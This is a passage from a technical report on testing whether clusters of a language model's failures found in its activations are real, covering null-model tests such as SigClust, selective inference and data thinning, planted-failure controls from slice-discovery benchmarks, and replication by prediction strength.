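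The gap statistic's weakness is that it compares the data with points spread evenly through a box. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others and often follow curves, like the horn that Mao and colleagues found, so they can differ from those points even when they contain no groups. This may partly explain why the gap statistic gave Rai and colleagues too many clusters in their smaller datasets.

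It can also miss real groups when there are few failures. Suppose 60 failures vary equally in 1,536 directions, and two failure types are 4 standard deviations apart in one of them. That separation accounts for about 0.26% of the total variance. Randomly dividing the 60 points into two halves reduces $W$ by 1/59, or 1.7%, on average, and k-means searches for a division that reduces it much more. Any test that relies on total squared distance would therefore miss the real groups, even though a plot of the right direction would show a clear gap.

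### Simulating from a single Gaussian

A Gaussian, or multivariate normal distribution, is a more realistic null model because it can match how much the real data vary in each direction. SigClust, a test for data with many dimensions and few points, uses this idea. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, describe the steps:

1. Split the real data with k-means at k = 2 and compute the cluster index, which is the sum of squared distances within the clusters divided by the total.
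2. Estimate the variance of the data along each principal component.
3. Simulate many datasets of the same size from a Gaussian with those variances.
4. Split each simulated dataset with k-means and compute its index.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated indices at least as low as the real one.

For a Gaussian whose variances along the principal components are $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$, Huang and colleagues show that the index for the best split of the whole distribution is

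$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

With only one direction, the 100 normal draws and the simulated datasets would both have an index of about 0.36, so the test would usually find no evidence of clusters. Two clumps 4 standard deviations apart would have an index of about 0.19, which is strong evidence against a single Gaussian.

The formula also implies that the test can detect the types only if they contribute a large share of the variance. In the earlier example where a direction unrelated to failure had a standard deviation of 50, k-means would split the data along that direction, the index would be about 0.36, and SigClust would report no clusters.

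Step 2 is difficult when there are more dimensions than failures. Suppose there are 50 points in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of the others. About 950 of the estimated variances will be zero, because 50 points can't vary in more than 49 directions. The original version of SigClust raises these zeros to the background level of 1. But the other estimates are already high enough to offset the zeros. Raising the zeros therefore makes the total variance too large and the main direction's share of it too small. By the formula above, the simulated datasets would have an index of about 0.78, whereas data from the true Gaussian would have an index of about 0.68, so the test would find clusters where none exist.

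This matters for activations because one or two components can hold more than half of the variance in some models. Huang and colleagues reduce the large variance estimates so that the total variance is correct. Their correction is too lenient in other cases, so they recommend combining the two methods.

Data can differ from a single Gaussian without containing separate groups. Huang and colleagues note that even uniform data may not count as one cluster when a cluster is defined as a single Gaussian. A curve, a skewed cloud or a few extreme points can also produce a small p-value. SigClust tests only one split into two clusters, but *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends it to the successive splits of a hierarchical clustering. This kind of clustering builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two most similar clusters.

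The same simulation works with any statistic. To test his silhouette of 0.26, for example, Akarlar could draw 61 points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian with the same variances as his data, cluster them as he did the real ones, record the silhouette and repeat this 1,000 times. This is the best default for most failure studies because it takes little compute, needs no special theory and can include every choice the team made.

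### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects the t-test when the groups were formed from the same data it compares. Gao and colleagues developed it for hierarchical clustering, and Chen and Witten (2022) extended it to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. The p-value is how often the centres would be at least this far apart if the true averages were equal, counting only datasets that would have given the same clusters.

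To compute it, the method moves the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centres and leaves everything else unchanged. Let $\phi$ be the distance between the centres after such a move, and let $S$ be the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. If the real distance is $D$, the p-value is

$$p = P(\phi \geq D \mid \phi \in S), \qquad \phi \sim \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}\;\chi_q$$

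where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the cluster sizes, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the $q$ dimensions, and $\chi_q$ is the length of a vector of $q$ independent standard normal numbers.

In the example with 100 draws, $D$ is about 1.6 and the standard error is 0.2, so the clusters are 8 standard errors apart. An ordinary test would give a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵. But there is no empty space between the halves, so if they move closer by more than about 0.025, some points near zero cross the boundary and k-means regroups them. $S$ therefore starts just below $D$, and the p-value is about 0.37. If there were a wide gap between the halves, they could move much closer before any point changed group, and the p-value would be tiny.

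Chen and Witten tested the method on 1,000 immune cells of a single type, each described by the activity of 500 genes. K-means with k = 5 returned clusters of 97 to 343 cells. The ordinary test found significant differences between all five, even after correction for multiple comparisons, while the selective test found none. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the method to several pairs of clusters, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts it to single features. A team could use the single-feature version to check whether a sparse autoencoder feature really differs between two clusters, provided the feature's values are roughly normal.

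The method assumes independent failures and normal noise of known size, but noise is hard to define for activations. A gene measurement has random error, while a model run on the same prompt under the same conditions gives the same vector. The team has to decide what counts as noise, perhaps the variation between paraphrases of a question, and that choice can greatly change the p-value. If the analyst in the example had set $\sigma$ to 0.1 instead of 1, the p-value would have fallen from 0.37 to almost zero. That would be correct under the assumptions, because with so little noise the low and high points do have different averages. But the points would still form a continuum, so a small selective p-value can't distinguish kinds of failure from differences of degree.

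Teams can estimate $\sigma$ from the data. Gao and colleagues show that overestimating it keeps false positives under control, but this also makes real differences harder to detect. If the noise is correlated between dimensions, the team also needs its covariance, and 60 failures are too few for a usable estimate in 1,536 dimensions.

Even with the right noise level, the test can only compare the clusters the algorithm returns, which may not match the true groups. Chen and Witten simulated 150 points in 10 dimensions from three groups. When the group centres were 2 or 3 standard deviations apart, k-means never recovered the groups exactly.

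### Data thinning

A team can't split the failures in half and test the clusters on the second half, but it can split each activation into two noisy copies. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, developed a general way to divide a single observation into independent parts. For normal data, one simple version is to draw a random number $W$ with the same variance as the noise in $X$ and form

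$$X^{(1)} = X + W, \qquad X^{(2)} = X - W$$

The covariance of the two parts is the variance of the noise in $X$ minus the variance of $W$. These variances are equal, so the covariance is zero. Normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the noise in the first part gives no information about the noise in the second. The team clusters the first parts, applies the resulting labels to the matching second parts and runs an ordinary test on the second parts. In the example with 100 draws, the two groups would still differ in $X^{(1)}$ but would have about the same average in $X^{(2)}$.

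The method works with any clustering algorithm, but each part is noisier than the original data. Two types separated by 4 standard deviations in the original are separated by only 2.8 in each part. With few failures, that loss can stop the algorithm from finding the types.

A bigger problem is that the method requires knowing the variance within each true cluster. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, point out that this is circular, because nobody can compute that variance without knowing the clusters. Suppose two equally common types are 4 apart and each has a variance of 1, so the variance of the whole dataset is 5. If the team uses 5 for $W$, the covariance between the two parts within each type is 1 − 5 = −4, so the parts are no longer independent. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong variance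 made the test find differences between two halves of a single true cluster and made it worse at finding differences between real clusters.

*On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) adds that the independence holds over repeated samples, not for the particular values observed. A thinning result therefore describes how the procedure performs on average and doesn't confirm that a particular set of clusters is real. For activations, where both the noise and the true clusters are unknown, thinning is more useful as a secondary check than as the main test.

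### A permutation test with fixed labels

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested failure clusters against shuffled data. It describes each of 1,253 test questions mainly by which of 18 language models fail it, and slightly by the question's meaning, without using activations. HDBSCAN found 25 clusters with a silhouette of 0.119, which is low.

To show that this value was not due to chance, Saban shuffled each model's results across the questions 1,000 times. This kept each model's pass rate but broke the link between different models' failures. The real silhouette was 0.140 in this run, far above the shuffled average of −0.085, and none of the shuffles scored as high.

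The test was easy to pass because it kept the original cluster labels, which the algorithm had already fitted to the real data, instead of clustering the shuffled data again. The random regroupings in Goudarzi and colleagues were easy to pass for the same reason. The 100 normal draws would also pass, although they contain no real groups. Shuffling the numbers while keeping the labels "low" and "high" reduces the difference between the groups from 1.6 to about 0, give or take 0.2, so the real difference is 8 standard deviations above the shuffled average. Clustering the shuffled numbers again would bring the difference back to 1.6.

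Saban kept the labels because repeating the clustering 1,000 times would have taken most of the computing budget. But 20 repeats would have been enough for a basic test. If the real value were more extreme than all 20, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

Clustering again would still leave two other explanations for a significant result. One is that some questions are harder than others for every model. Shuffling removes that pattern too, so questions that differ only in difficulty could produce a significant result. The other is missing data. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. About half of the questions (626 of 1,253) come from those benchmarks, so each of those 12 models has the same value for all of them. That alone could create clusters, and shuffling would break them up. A better null would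 keep the missing entries in place and simulate the remaining results from a statistical model in which questions differ only in difficulty.

A second dataset in *FailureScope* has a silhouette of 0.92, but the format of the data inflates this score. The dataset records whether each of five models passed or failed 363 conversation tasks, so there are at most 32 possible patterns. Many tasks share the same pattern and so have no distance between them, which pushes the silhouette towards 1 regardless of what caused the failures.

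### Three clusters among 21 dialogues

An informal study posted on an online forum did use activations. It ran 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to see when the model would stop following an instruction, such as never to use contractions. The model broke the instruction in 21 dialogues. The activations from those dialogues formed three clusters with a silhouette of 0.606, which the study described as tight and distinct. The silhouette was only 0.209 for the five dialogues in which the model kept to the instruction, but five are too few to be much of a baseline.

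A suitable null would be 21 points drawn from a single Gaussian and clustered the same way. Its silhouette depends mainly on how many directions the variance is spread across. If nearly all the variance lies along one line, cutting the Gaussian in half gives a silhouette of about 0.55, so the study's 0.606 would be unremarkable. But the first principal component in this study held only 52% of the variance. With the other 48% spread over several directions, the same cut gives about 0.3. Choosing the best of several clusterings would raise that somewhat, but 0.606 would probably still be unusual for a Gaussian.

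However, the cluster sizes are 16, 4 and 1. A cluster with one member scores 0 by convention, so the other 20 dialogues must average about 0.64. One main group and a few distant points could easily produce that. For example, a dialogue scores 0.64 if its average distance is 1 to the rest of its group and 2.75 to the nearest other group. The data may therefore differ from a Gaussian because they contain outliers, which is much weaker evidence than a claim of three kinds of failure would need. The study describes the result as mostly one mode with outliers.

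### Depression biotypes

Psychiatry has a well-known example of clusters that looked convincing until other researchers compared them with data that has no clusters. Drysdale and colleagues (2017), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, used brain scans from 1,188 people. They selected connections between brain regions that were related to symptoms, then looked for combinations of these connections that correlated strongly with combinations of symptoms. They clustered 220 patients on two of these combinations and found four groups, which they called biotypes. Classifiers could identify the biotypes from scans with 82–93% sensitivity and specificity, and the biotypes predicted who would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

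Dinga and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression or anxiety. They also found extremely high correlations between connections and symptoms, and the best clustering had three groups. They then added two tests, checking the correlations by shuffling the data and comparing the clusters with those in data simulated from a single Gaussian. Neither the correlations nor the clusters were statistically significant.

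A procedure can easily produce high correlations when it selects from tens of thousands of connections and fits them to fewer than 200 people. Failure studies have similar proportions, with thousands of activation dimensions and perhaps a few hundred wrong answers. If a team selects the dimensions that best predict failure before clustering on them, it has to repeat that selection on the null data.

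The re-analysis doesn't prove that the original biotypes are false. The second sample was smaller and more varied, and a test that fails to reject a single Gaussian may lack power. The classifiers' accuracy is weak evidence either way, since a classifier can learn an arbitrary boundary. The treatment results are more informative because treatment response is a separate outcome, although patients who differ only by degree could also respond differently.

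### Untrained networks as a null model

A Gaussian null tests whether the activations form groups, but not whether those groups have anything to do with what the model learned. In the earlier example of date questions, two date formats could produce two real clusters in almost any network, because their input tokens differ. Running the same prompts through an untrained network with the same architecture can show whether this is happening. The untrained network's weights are random, so it has learned nothing about dates.

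*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research should use such networks routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently significant brain activity, because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper proposes running the full analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies. If $T$ is the statistic of interest, the p-value is

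$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

The paper applies this test to probes rather than clusters. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than random guessing at every layer. But probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT also did well, and probes on the trained model were not significantly better at any layer. When the task was identifying parts of speech, the trained model's probes beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

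A third experiment used probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. It kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones, so training those layers had added something, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

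To use this test on failure clusters, a team would run the questions the trained model got wrong through copies with randomised weights and repeat the whole clustering on each copy. Comparing silhouettes is of limited use, because random weights also change how the variance is spread. The adjusted Rand index between the trained model's clusters and those from each copy is more informative. If the copies group the same questions together, the clusters probably reflect the wording or format of the input. The team can also check whether some separate outcome, such as how often a hint corrects the answer, varies more between the trained model's clusters than between the clusters from the copies.

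Some of the paper's less compute-intensive nulls don't work for clustering. Randomly rotating the activations leaves the distances between points unchanged, so k-means would return the same clusters. Randomising only the later layers has no effect if the team records activations from before those layers. Randomising everything after the embeddings, as in the Pythia experiment, is a more demanding test than randomising the whole network, because the null includes whatever the embeddings encode about the words.

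Clusters of sparse autoencoder features need this control too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that these autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. A cluster with a readable description could therefore come from an untrained network.

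## Testing the method on failures with known causes

A team can test whether a pipeline detects real categories by creating failures with different, known causes, running the pipeline on them and counting how many of the causes it recovers. This positive control complements the test on data without groups, which shows what the same pipeline returns when there is nothing to find.

Any result is hard to interpret without a positive control. Suppose a team clusters 200 failures and finds no categories. If the same pipeline separates two planted causes nine times out of ten, the failures probably have no division like the planted one, but if it separates them only one time in ten, the team has learned almost nothing. If the team instead finds five clusters, a comparison with null data can show that they are tighter than chance would make them, but not whether two of them share a cause or whether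 the pipeline has scattered a sixth cause across all five.

### Ways to plant a failure

Most published tests plant failures by corrupting a classifier's training data. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, trained a network to sort X-rays into five age groups, after adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group. The test images had no such mark, so a network that relied on it would fail on mid-puberty cases. With each of the three marks, the worst cluster their method found consisted of mid-puberty images. Of the training images they identified as contributing most to these errors, about 80% carried the mark. But every mid-puberty training image carried it, so this figure doesn't distinguish the effect of the mark from that of the age group.

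Planting a failure in a model doesn't always work. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained networks to detect squares in simple drawings and gave wrong labels to training images with certain combinations of features, such as a square together with a circle. When they mislabelled every image in the chosen groups, the networks always learned the intended errors. When they flipped each label with a probability of 50%, all the intended errors appeared in 36 of 50 networks. At 30%, this happened in only 5 of 50. Leaving the groups out of the training data never worked. Before scoring the clustering, a team therefore has to confirm that the model makes the planted errors.

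A team can fine-tune a language model to have two faults. In the earlier example of date questions, there are 47 days between 3 March and 19 April. A model that treats every month as 30 days long answers 46, and one that counts both end dates answers 48, so the team can tell from the wrong answer which fault produced it. The team could train the model to make one error when the starting day is an odd number and the other when it is even. If it instead assigned one fault to hotel bookings and the other to hospital visits, any method that sorts prompts by topic would pass the test.

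Fine-tuning controls what the model answers but not how it computes the answer. With questions like this one, the model might learn to find the correct answer and then subtract or add one, so the two faults would share most of their computation. This is less likely with questions that span several months, because the 30-day rule is often wrong by more than one on those questions.

The team can control the mechanism of failure more closely by damaging known components. They pick two components that the model needs for date arithmetic and disable one at random on each question. Because the choice is random, topic and wording can't explain clusters that match the disabled component. However, disabling a component also removes whatever it normally adds to later activations, so the clusters may show only which component is missing. The team can check this by looking at questions that the damaged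 model still answers correctly. If those fall into the same two clusters, the clusters reflect the damage and not the failures.

### Scoring the recovery

Plumb and colleagues score a method with two thresholds. For a cluster $C$ and the set $P$ of failures from one planted cause, the precision of the cluster is

$$\mathrm{precision}(C,P) = \frac{|C \cap P|}{|C|}$$

A cluster belongs to a cause if its precision for that cause is at least 0.8. The method finds a cause if the clusters that belong to it together contain at least 80% of that cause's failures. The discovery rate is the share of planted causes found, and the false discovery rate is the share of clusters that belong to no cause.

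Suppose a model makes 200 errors, of which 180 come from three planted causes, and the pipeline returns four clusters:

| | Cause A | Cause B | Cause C | Not planted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 55 |
| Cluster 2 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 45 |
| Cluster 3 | 6 | 50 | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| Cluster 4 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 13 | 40 |

Clusters 1 and 2 have precisions of 0.91 and 0.89 for cause A and together contain 90 of its 100 failures. Cluster 3 has a precision of 0.83 for cause B and contains 50 of its 60 failures. Cluster 4 contains nearly all of cause C's failures, but its precision is only 0.45. Causes A and B therefore count as discovered and cluster 4 counts as a false discovery, which gives a discovery rate of 2/3 and a false discovery rate of 1/4.

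Another common measure, precision-at-10, uses only the ten highest-ranked members of a cluster, such as those nearest its centre. If eight of the ten in cluster 4 came from cause C, the cluster would score 0.8, even though more than half of its members did not come from that cause.

The discovery rate does not penalise the pipeline for splitting cause A in two. Plumb and colleagues chose this because someone who sees a cluster of zebras with people and another of zebras without people can combine them. But a study of failure mechanisms would report two mechanisms where there is one. The adjusted Rand index counts the split as an error. It is 0.40 for the table above (with the unplanted failures as a fourth group) and would rise to 0.61 if the pipeline merged clusters 1 and 2. It's worth reporting both measures, along with the number of clusters per cause.

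If one cause produces 85% of the failures, even random clusters will mostly pass the precision threshold, so the team should score shuffled cluster labels as well. There must also be only one correct way to divide the failures. If a network fails on every image with a circle or a stripe, the failures divide equally well into "circle" and "stripe without circle" or into "stripe" and "circle without stripe". A method that returned one division would score badly against the other, so Plumb and colleagues excluded such combinations.

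### Slice discovery

Most of these tests come from research on slice discovery, which looks for groups of inputs (slices) on which a classifier does unusually badly. Many slice discovery methods cluster the classifier's own activations, so they closely resemble the methods this report examines.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searched the last hidden layer for the region with the highest average loss, subject to a minimum size so that the search could not settle on a few outliers. In a network that guesses gender from photographs, the regions contained side views, young children and shadowed faces. In a model that rates product reviews, one region held reviews in Spanish. They judged the method by inspecting what it found. That can show that a group has a theme, but not how many other groups the search missed.

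Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built the first large benchmark in which the causes of failure are known. It has 1,235 settings based on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weakness planted in each setting was a subclass that was rare in training, an irrelevant feature correlated with the label, or a subclass with noisy labels. Their method, also called Domino, clusters inputs using their embeddings, their true labels and the classifier's predictions. It identified 36% of the planted weaknesses, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

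In the Domino experiments on trained image classifiers, using the classifier's own activations gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 points lower than using embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. The gap was much smaller when the planted weakness was a correlation, probably because a classifier that relies on a feature also represents it. For correlation slices in photographs, sorting the images by true and predicted label worked better than Domino, so a positive control should include a baseline this simple.

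Even activations from a network with random weights partly recovered the known failures. With simulated predictions, they reached a precision-at-10 of about 0.34, compared with 0.57 for CLIP embeddings.

Plumb and colleagues pointed out that the Domino benchmark planted only one weakness per model, which tests whether a method can find a fault but not whether it can tell two apart. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, planted one to three in each of 100 networks. The drawings had few enough features for them to verify that the networks had no other systematic errors, which is what makes a false discovery rate possible. They also proposed a method, PlaneSpot, which reduces the last hidden layer to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence and fits a mixture of Gaussians. They compared it with Spotlight, Domino and Barlow, a method based on decision trees, and then repeated the test with faults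 planted in classifiers of real photographs:

| Method | Causes found, drawings | False discoveries, drawings | Causes found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The drop on photographs is larger than it looks, because Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 for that test. The false discovery rates also look somewhat better than they should, because they exclude every network in which a method found none of the planted causes.

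All four methods did worse when a network had more faults, and all but Spotlight did worse on faults that affected fewer images. When PlaneSpot missed a planted fault, on average 57% of that fault's images were in clusters that combined it with another planted fault. Plumb and colleagues inspected the two-dimensional maps for the ten networks where this merging was worst. In eight of them, the faults were visibly separate, so the clustering step had lost a distinction that was present in the activations. A team that saw only the final clusters might have concluded that they had chosen the wrong layer.

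PlaneSpot's results also depended on its settings. On 20 networks reserved for tuning, it found 57% of the faults when it gave the network's confidence no weight and 95% when it used the best weight. A team can choose settings on planted failures before applying a method to natural ones, where it can't tune this way because the true causes are unknown.

Wang and colleagues came closest to clustering by cause. They require the errors in a group to be "wrong for the same reason", and they define that reason as the training examples responsible for the error. For each error, they estimate how much its loss would change if the network were retrained without a given training example, then run k-means on a compressed version of these estimates. On part of SpotCheck, their method found 91% of the faults and PlaneSpot found 85%, but their method's false discovery rate was 15%, compared with 7% for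 PlaneSpot. On the Domino benchmark, they report tighter clusters than Domino's in nearly every setting. This is weak evidence because k-means minimises their measure of tightness.

One cluster of errors from a standard image classifier contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images most responsible for the errors all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Grouping the errors by topic would have separated the snakes from the clocks.

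*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base the answer on those predictions. It clusters errors by the concepts that most influenced the output, and reports that this recovers well-known biases better than earlier methods. Ordinary language models have no concept layer, so the method cannot be applied to them directly.

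### What people conclude from the clusters

People can misdescribe a cluster even when it matches a real weakness. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with natural errors by showing 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a network had missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the network handled badly. The researchers then collected new photographs matching the description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

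Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check. Among these, 73% of the descriptions for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

How well a description fitted the group did not predict whether it was correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions. This happens because the methods select errors. If a network recognises 90% of zebras standing near people, a method can still return a coherent group made up of the other 10%, and the reader will conclude that the people in the picture cause the problem. All three students who viewed a group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, so a single researcher's names for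 the clusters are weak evidence. Researchers can test a name by collecting new cases that fit it, including ones the model gets right.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to build tests with known answers for language models, though mostly without using activations. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how completely a method lists a model's weaknesses. Nobody has the full list for a real model, so they wrote a list of weaknesses and simulated the scores of a hypothetical model that does worse on the matching questions. They also limited how many weaknesses a method could report, so that it could not score well by offering many narrow descriptions. Simulated scores are easy to produce, and the correct answer is known, but a simulated model has no internal states to cluster.

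In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) deliberately made some questions harder than others. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a project's code in a set of linked tables, which took one lookup for some questions and three for others. The model got 7.5% of the one-lookup questions wrong and 65% of the three-lookup questions. Their procedure, JANUS, tests a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions and does no clustering. It confirmed six error patterns, but five of them involved three-lookup questions and so came from a single cause. Counting each confirmed pattern as a separate kind of failure would have given far too many.

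Repantis and colleagues also measured how large an effect must be for JANUS to detect it. In simulations with 160 examples, where one property truly raised the error rate, JANUS confirmed that property in only 3.3% of runs when the increase was 10 percentage points. The confirmation rate reached about 80% only when the increase was 36–37 points. JANUS had confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, but the simulations show that it can miss real effects, so they don't conclude that the model's errors there are random. To measure false positives, they shuffled the errors so that any pattern JANUS reported would be false. It reported at least one in 2.6–8.5% of runs, depending on the dataset.

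Other projects check their categories without knowing the true causes of the failures. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of language models and agent software and derived 536 descriptions of failure modes. To test whether an error recurs, they built new tasks that kept its suspected trigger but changed the setting. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. These figures show that the descriptions fit the failures, but not how many of the 536 share a cause. With about 2.3 failures per description, the method could often be splitting failures with the same cause into separate categories. Testing it on planted failures would reveal this.

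None of these tests involves planting two faults in a language model and checking whether clustering its activations can separate them. For now, a team that clusters activations has to build that control itself.

### Planted and natural failures

The main objection to planted failures is that they may be easier to separate than natural ones. Plumb and colleagues raise this themselves, since hardly any natural error comes from a group whose training labels were all wrong. Their experiment on photographs adds to this concern because it over-represented broad faults. They could use only the 65 of 90 networks that had learned every planted fault, and networks learned narrow faults less often.

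Some researchers use natural failures that experts have labelled. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces such a dataset for systems that locate objects in images. Gupta and colleagues, who grouped robot failures by written explanations, checked their method on kitchen failures that experts had sorted into eight types. The AI-written explanation agreed with the expert's in 76% of the simulated videos but only 57% of those from a real robot. Natural failures are less artificial than planted ones, but the expert labels describe what visibly went wrong rather than the cause inside the network.

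A better answer to the objection is to make the planted failures harder until the method stops working. The team can vary how much the causes overlap, how rare they are and how strongly they affect the answers. For example, suppose two causes differ along one direction of the activations, with a standard deviation of 1 within each cause, and k-means splits a large sample into two clusters. The table gives the precision of the cluster that contains the rarer cause:

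| Rarer cause's share of failures | Causes 4 apart | Causes 3 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 93% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% |
| 10% | 70% | 32% |
| 5% | 16% | 12% |

Causes at a distance of 4 have a visible gap between them, but k-means still fails to separate them when one produces only 5% of the failures. Splitting the common cause in two reduces the total squared distance more than separating out the rare one does. A test with two equally common causes would not have revealed this problem.

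Real activations vary in many other directions, so the team should run the sweep under realistic conditions, for example by mixing the planted failures into the natural ones before clustering. The sweep can't show how rare or distinct the natural causes are, but it limits what the team can claim. Suppose the pipeline reliably separates planted causes that each produce at least 20% of the failures and lie at least 4 standard deviations apart. If it finds no division among the natural failures, the team can rule out two causes of that size and separation, but not a cause that produces 5% of the failures.

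## Repeating the clustering on new prompts and new runs

A pipeline that recovers planted causes can still return groups of natural failures that exist only in the prompts the team happened to use. To find out, the team repeats the clustering with something changed and measures how well the two groupings agree. It can change four things:

| What changes | What agreement between the groupings would show |
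|---|---|
| The starting centres of k-means | The algorithm reaches the same solution on the same data |
| The sample of failures, such as a random 80% of them | The groups don't depend on a few unusual failures |
| The random seed for generating text | The groups don't depend on which answers the model happened to give |
| The prompts | The groups extend beyond the inputs the team chose |

Only new prompts test whether the categories reflect more than a feature of the original inputs. For example, the clusters caused by a stray line break in some date questions would reappear with any number of new seeds and subsamples. Masoero, Thomas and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* that clusters in cancer data may replicate well within one study but not appear in another.

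Changing the generation seed is an even weaker test if the team records activations before the answer begins, because the new seed then changes only which prompts count as failures.

### Split halves and prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, proposed a score for how well the clusters in one half of a dataset predict those in the other. Applied to failures, the procedure is:

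1. Divide the prompts at random into a training half and a test half, keeping all responses to a prompt on the same side.
2. Cluster each half separately into k groups.
3. Assign every test failure to the nearest training centre, which gives the test half a second grouping.
4. For each test cluster, compute the share of its pairs that the second grouping keeps together.

The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares:

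$$\mathrm{ps}(k) = \min_{1 \le j \le k} \; \frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)} \sum_{i \neq i' \in A_j} D_{ii'}$$

Here $A_j$ is the set of failures in test cluster $j$, $n_j$ is their number, and $D_{ii'}$ is 1 if the training centres put failures $i$ and $i'$ in the same group and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the test half has 60 failures in three clusters:

| Test cluster | How the training centres divide it | Pairs kept together | Share |
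|---|---|---|---|
| 30 failures | 30 | 435 of 435 | 1.00 |
| 20 failures | 19 and 1 | 171 of 190 | 0.90 |
| 10 failures | 8 and 2 | 28 + 1 = 29 of 45 | 0.64 |

The prediction strength is 0.64, although the average share is 0.85. Tibshirani and Walther use the minimum because an average over many clusters can be high even when one of them doesn't replicate. But the minimum can depend on very few failures. If the training centres had divided the smallest cluster into 9 and 1, its share would have been 0.80. It is therefore better to average the score over several random splits, as Tibshirani and Walther recommend, and to report each cluster's share too.

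They suggest choosing the largest k with a score above 0.8 or 0.9, partly because of how the score behaves when k is too large and k-means has to cut a real cluster in two. A round cluster has no natural place to cut, so the cuts in the training and test data cross at a random angle. If they cross at right angles, the training centres split each of the two test clusters down the middle and keep only about half of its pairs of points together. Averaged over all angles, the score for large samples is at most 2/3, which is below both thresholds.

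The score did well in their simulations when the data had no separate groups or the groups were far apart. It correctly gave a single cluster in all 50 datasets of evenly spread points in ten dimensions. It also gave the right number in all 50 datasets with three groups in 1,000 dimensions, where the gap statistic succeeded in only 8. However, neighbouring groups in the three-group test were 20 standard deviations apart. With four groups only 2.5 standard deviations apart, the score gave a single cluster in 35 of 50 datasets.

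A low score can therefore mean that the sample is too small or the algorithm is unsuitable. Tibshirani and Walther clustered gene-activity data from 85 breast cancer patients, in which an earlier study had found at least four subtypes. The scores for two, three and four clusters were 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34, so none passed. They used fewer genes than the original study and a different algorithm. The subtypes later became a standard example of useful clusters.

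The score can also be too high. Suppose k is 2 and the training half contains three extreme failures, which k-means puts in a cluster of their own. Every failure in the test half may then be closest to the other training centre, so every pair stays together and the score is 1, even if the test half contains two real clusters. The version that Akhanli and Hennig describe also swaps the halves and repeats the calculation, which would expose this problem.

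To test the categories on new prompts, the team can use the original failures as the training half and the new ones as the test half. The formula is the same, but a high score is now stronger evidence that the categories are real. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the clusters writes the new prompts, because the team may unintentionally write more examples of the groups it already knows.

### Bootstrap and consensus clustering

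The bootstrap imitates collecting a new dataset by drawing from the existing one with replacement. The team draws 200 times from a set of 200 prompts, so some prompts appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It then clusters the failures from the drawn prompts, compares the result with the original clusters, and repeats the whole process perhaps 100 times.

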